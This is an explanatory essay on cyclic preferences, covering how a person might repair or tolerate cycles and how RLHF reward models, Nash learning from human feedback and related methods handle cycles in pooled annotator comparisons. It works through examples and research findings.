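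### Leaving a cycle alone

Some cycles may not be worth removing. Fred's cycle among three lunches is harmless, and removing it would leave him with an order that he might not recognize as his own.

He could instead act only on comparisons that nobody has good reason to dispute. The three economists disagree about every pair of the participant's gambles. But they would all agree that A, B and C are each better than a 25 per cent chance of $400, since each offers at least as large a prize and a better chance of winning it. Someone choosing on the participant's behalf could safely rule out that gamble and treat A, B and C as unranked.

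This policy can also protect a person from the money pump. Suppose Maria trades only when the new contract is better by every plausible account of her preferences. She then refuses all the dean's swaps, because the plausible accounts disagree about each one, and she refuses to pay $20 for a contract she already has. She keeps A without deciding how the three contracts compare.

The drawback is that she also keeps whichever contract she happened to start with. If the dean had first handed her C, she would have kept C. If she starts with nothing and must sign one of the three, the undisputed comparisons don't determine which. She then has to pick, perhaps by drawing lots, but she can do so without pretending that the result is her true order. That may be enough for a choice she will face once. If she has to make many related decisions over several years, a stable order is more useful to her,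 even if part of it is arbitrary.

### What a faithful order would need

An order has a good claim to be the person's own if it meets the following conditions:

- It keeps every preference that plays no part in a cycle.
- Whenever it overrules a preference, there is evidence of a mistake that goes beyond the cycle itself.
- The person accepts it after seeing which of her choices it overrules, and would still accept it if the experimenter presented the cycle differently.
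- It doesn't change when an option that she will never choose appears or disappears.
- It leaves options unranked when the evidence doesn't favour either.

The last condition conflicts with the goal of ranking every option, and so with assigning utility numbers. The fourth condition rules out any method that simply follows a person's preference when only two options are available, because a third option can complete a cycle.

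The case is harder to resolve when the evidence supports one order and the participant accepts another. Suppose good evidence shows that the participant neglects small differences in probability, which supports the order C, B, A. But on seeing the cycle, the participant reverses the choice of C over A and is happy with A, B, C. If the participant had said beforehand that the aim was to win as much as possible on average, someone should point out that A has the lowest average, so this order fails the participant's own standard. Without such a standard, the economist has no more right than the participant to say how much a larger prize is worth, and A, B, C should stand as long as the participant accepts it.

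Acceptance can also conflict with the first condition. While thinking about a cycle in her dessert preferences, the dieter may decide that she has been wrong about breakfast too, even though her breakfast preferences were consistent. She can include this change if she makes the repair herself, but a formal method that uses only her past choices has no basis for it, and anyone who makes it on her behalf is guessing.

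## What happens to cycles when AI systems learn from human comparisons?

Developers of AI systems also build transitive orders from other people's choices. To teach a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, which responses are better, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train the model on the answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard version gives each response a single score, so it produces a transitive order even if people's choices contain cycles.

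### One score per response

The developer first trains a reward model, a second AI model that gives each response y a score r(y) and uses the scores to predict which response people will choose. The prediction usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A response that leads by log 2, or about 0.69, wins two times out of three. Under the model, if A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C by the same odds, then A must beat C by 4 to 1.

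The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable, then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a free choice of scores, responses are ranked by their average chance of beating a response drawn at random from those used for comparisons. This happens because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. If the model predicted too few wins for A, for example, raising A's score would improve the fit. The ranking is a form of the Borda count, so a response's score depends on which opponents it meets.

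### Three equally common types of annotator

Suppose the people who compare the responses, known as annotators, come in three equally common types, with the same rankings as the voters in the Condorcet paradox: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of them choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use this case to show that the result depends on which pairs the annotators compare:

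| Pairs compared equally often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| A with B, B with C | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | A, B, C |
| B with C, C with A | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | B, C, A |
| C with A, A with B | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | C, A, B |

With balanced data, each response wins half its comparisons, so the scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of annotators agree on each. Without comparisons of C with A, the model predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, although only a third of annotators prefer A to C. The annotators are the same in every row, so the order comes entirely from the sampling.

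This can happen even when annotators compare every pair. If they compare C with A half as often as the other pairs, A still comes first, though it leads B by only about 0.17.

Near-copies of a response can also change the ranking. Suppose half of the responses drawn for comparison are paraphrases of A, and B and C make up a quarter each. C is now compared with A twice as often as with B, and it usually beats A. The average win rates are 54 per cent for C, 50 per cent for A and 46 per cent for B, so C ranks first.

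Further training can make a model almost certain to write a response that scores only modestly higher than the others. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original model's probability of writing each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and a higher β means a weaker penalty for changing the model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A, B or C, and their scores are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The trained model writes A 57 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 97 per cent of the time with β = 5.

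### Whose cycle is it?

In this case, every annotator has a transitive ranking, and the cycle appears only when the developer pools their answers. But annotators with cycles of their own could produce the same data. Suppose all of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but pick the option they like less a third of the time. Two thirds of the answers on each pair would again follow the cycle, and the reward model would learn the same scores.

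Even when annotators' rankings are transitive, pooled comparisons don't show who holds which ranking. Kim, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) that two populations can produce the same pooled results on every pair even if different shares of them rank each response first.

Pooled data can reveal cycles in individual annotators' preferences only if the majorities are large. If every annotator has a transitive ranking, the triangle inequality implies that the majorities on all three steps of a cycle can't exceed two thirds at once. Random errors can't push them all above that limit, because errors pull each majority towards one half. If 80 per cent of answers supported each step, some annotators' preferences would have to be cyclic.

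With smaller majorities, a researcher needs the same annotator to compare all three pairs, preferably more than once, as in Birnbaum's experiments on gambles. The data can show only pooled cycles if different people judge different pairs, and no cycles at all if each prompt has only two responses.

### Cycles in the training data

Researchers have published few figures on how often cycles occur in human preference data for AI. Most of the figures from 2025 and 2026 are for AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human annotators.

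*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human judgements between pairs of long answers to questions, but examines transitivity only in AI judges. Many of the human labels could not have revealed a cycle. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and favour one comment over another if it was posted later and had a higher vote score. Each comment has only one score, so these labels are transitive even if the voters' preferences were not.

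In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared replies written to counter claims, and between 83 and 89 per cent of each evaluator's choices agreed with the ranking those choices implied. But each evaluator saw only 170 of the 8,385 possible pairs for each claim. A random selection of that size contains only about three complete triples (sets of three replies in which every pair is compared), so it provides almost no evidence about cycles.

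The rates for AI judges vary widely with the model and method:

- In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a small version of the Llama 3 model violated transitivity 10.8 per cent of the time.
- In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the rate was only 2 per cent for the larger GPT-4o, with its judgements averaged over the ratings it might have given. When judges ranked pairs directly, writing out their reasoning first made them more accurate but less transitive.

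A low average rate of cycles can hide a few very inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33 and 50 per cent of documents had at least one cyclic triple. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4 per cent) were cyclic. Choosing by coin toss would produce 14 on average, and the maximum with eight options is 20. Removing the cycles by reversing as few comparisons as possible did not bring the rankings closer to human ratings, so the cycles were more useful as a warning about particular documents than as something to correct.

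Pásztor and colleagues report cycles in 57 per cent of prompts, but the choices were made by models rather than directly by people. They trained five scoring models on human ratings of responses, one for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. A majority vote of the models then decided between each pair of 20 responses. Each model's scores are transitive, so the cycles came from the voting. There were fewer cycles than one would expect if the attributes were unrelated. Five independent random rankings of 20 options would produce about 79 cyclic triples on average, but more than three quarters of the prompts had fewer than ten cycles of any length.

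Some developers also remove cycles before training. The method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a reward model trained on human-verified data. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles in AI feedback mainly as noise to filter out, but acknowledges that this may discard real intransitive preferences. Researchers can't tell from the cleaned data how often the original judgements formed cycles.

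Even a single AI model's cycles can come from pooling its choices. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model may choose by different transitive rankings on different occasions, much like a person who changes her mind, so its combined choices look incoherent. A statistical model that allows for several rankings can recover them.

### Cycles multiply with the number of responses

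In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a reward model can match every majority preference, barring ties, if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They require only that the response the majority prefers get the higher score, so the result applies to every scoring method, including Bradley–Terry.

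They also prove that cycles become almost certain as responses multiply. With n responses, the chance of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem requires at least three annotators, each with a strict ranking drawn independently at random. It therefore rules out individual cycles by assumption, and every cycle it counts comes from pooling.

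The simplest version assumes that all rankings are equally likely. With three annotators, any given set of three responses then has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle. Ninety-nine responses can form 33 separate sets of three. The chance that none of these sets forms a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 85 per cent. The chance of a cycle anywhere among the 99 responses is higher, because other sets of three could also form one.

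Annotators don't rank responses purely at random, so Liu and colleagues also allow some responses to be better than others. In this version, each response has a weight, and an annotator fills in her ranking from the top, with the chance of choosing each remaining response proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, which gives every set of three responses some minimum chance of forming a cycle. If a few responses are far better than the rest, that minimum can be tiny, and the theorem may show that a cycle is likely only when the number of responses is enormous. In their simulation with just three responses, cycles appeared in about 6 per cent of possible populations.

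A cycle also does little harm if it involves only mediocre responses. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a majority prefers a fourth to each of them. A reward model can't represent the cycle, but it can still rank the fourth response first. Their more troubling result is therefore that, under the same assumptions, the chance that such an overall winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves that chance.

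### Training without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, preserves cycles in people's preferences. The developer trains a model to predict the result of each comparison without using scores. Two language models then play a game in which each tries to write the response people would prefer. In the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing how it responds.

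With the three equally common types of annotator, the solution is to write each of A, B and C a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote C, since two thirds of annotators prefer C. Against the equal mixture, every response wins half the time. Kim and colleagues note that, without the penalty for moving away from the original model, Nash learning follows a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses the lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average.

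The probabilities that Nash learning assigns to responses needn't match the share of annotators who rank each one first. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators rank the responses A, B, C; 35 per cent rank them B, C, A; and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. The model then writes A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent, although more annotators rank B first than C. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, even by 51 per cent to 49, the model always writes that response, so Nash learning preserves minority preferences only when there is no such winner.

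Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a Leader responds first and a Follower, who sees the response, tries to improve on it. In the Condorcet case, the Follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. The Leader expects this and chooses the response that loses by the smallest margin. With the 40, 35 and 25 per cent split, that is A, which 40 per cent of annotators prefer to C.

The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another response. Suppose the three types are equally common and the user ranks A first. If each response is drawn from the equal mixture, she has a 56 per cent chance of seeing A within two attempts and a 70 per cent chance within three. With the Leader and Follower, these chances rise to 67 and 100 per cent, because the Follower goes round the cycle without repeating a response.

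In an experiment with a small language model, the Follower's responses beat the Leader's 60.5 per cent of the time. The judge was the same preference function used in training, so this is weak evidence that people would prefer them too. With a larger model, an AI judge again favoured the Follower's responses, but the Follower's accuracy in following precise instructions was 62 per cent, against 72 per cent for the Leader.

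In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue that Nash learning is pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. Their alternative moves repeatedly from one response to another, favouring moves that people would like. In the symmetric Condorcet case, it also ends with equal probabilities if it starts with them. They prove that both methods stay close to ordinary training with scores when the cyclic part of people's preferences is small. Whether the added complexity is worthwhile therefore depends on how often people's preferences form cycles, which researchers have rarely measured.

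### Separating the scores from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep a score for each response but add a second term for cycles, much as the Hodge decomposition splits a person's choices into two parts. The logarithm of the odds that x beats y is

[r(x) − r(y)] + c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cyclic term. In the simplest version, each response also has an arrow pointing somewhere on a circle, and c(x, y) is proportional to the sine of the angle from x's arrow to y's. If A, B and C have equal scores and their arrows are 120 degrees apart, each has the same advantage over the next. Multiplying the sine by 0.8 makes that advantage log 2, which reproduces the two-thirds majorities exactly. The multiplier can vary with the prompt, so the model can learn stronger cycles for some questions than for others.

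An earlier method, the General Preference Model, represented each response only by an arrow. On a circle, an arrow can beat only the arrows in the half circle to one side of it. Three arrows that form a cycle don't fit in a half circle, so no fourth response can beat all three. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle makes an overall winner impossible. If each response also has a separate score, a response with a high enough score can beat every response in the cycle.

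The training method emphasizes the scores first and brings in the cyclic term gradually. In the main experiments, the first round doubles the weight of the scores and ignores the cyclic term. By the third and last round, the scores still have the larger weight, about 1.58 compared with 0.42 for the cyclic term.

Huang and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. It learned to pick the winner sooner than the General Preference Model did, and was more accurate in the end. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models can tell good responses from bad ones, the gains were smaller:

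| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | Best General Preference Model | Scores plus cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

A language model trained with the full method also won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9 per cent for one trained with Bradley–Terry scores. AI models judged the comparisons.

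These results suggest that the method produces better reward models, but they don't show that human preferences contain cycles. A single score is enough to rank correct responses above incorrect ones, so the improvement on RewardBench 2 could come from the model's greater flexibility. Some gains are also similar in size to the effects of minor design choices. In one version of the Llama model, removing a limit on the length of the arrows raised the average by 0.58 points, while the method's advantage over Bradley–Terry was 0.85 points.

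The separation is also incomplete. The second term is purely cyclic only if the arrows cancel out on average. In the trained Gemma model they did not, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the second term may contain some of the transitive order.

### One user with a cycle

A random mixture is a reasonable compromise between people who disagree. In the symmetric Condorcet case, each type of annotator gets its favourite response a third of the time, whereas a fixed response would always give one type its last choice. The benefit is less clear for a single user whose own preferences form a cycle.

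If her ranking changes from day to day, an equal mixture gives her that day's favourite only a third of the time, so asking what she wants today would work better. If she has a stable cycle, she would always prefer some other response to the one she gets, whether or not the system chose it at random. The mixture does guarantee that she would prefer its responses to those of any rival system at least half the time. That is valuable to a company whose chatbot competes with others, but much less so to someone who just wants an answer. She might even be worse off, because she could ask for the same advice twice and get different answers.

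For the choices that the participant in the brain-imaging experiment made among gambles A, B and C, the Nash solution is a mixture that offers A 24 per cent of the time, B 36 per cent and C 40 per cent. Four of the repair methods rank B last, but the mixture offers it more often than A because B is the only gamble that beats C.

Taking turns can be worse for a user with cyclic preferences. A user with a transitive ranking stops asking when she reaches her favourite, but one who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would like every new response better than the last, so she could keep asking indefinitely. If each request costs a few cents, the Follower becomes a money pump, although nobody designed it to exploit her.

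It would be more helpful to show her all three responses together and let her pick one. If she has been ignoring small differences, as Tversky's students did, the system could also point out how those differences add up. If her preferences still form a cycle, the system can keep the response she picked and stop offering replacements unless she asks for them.
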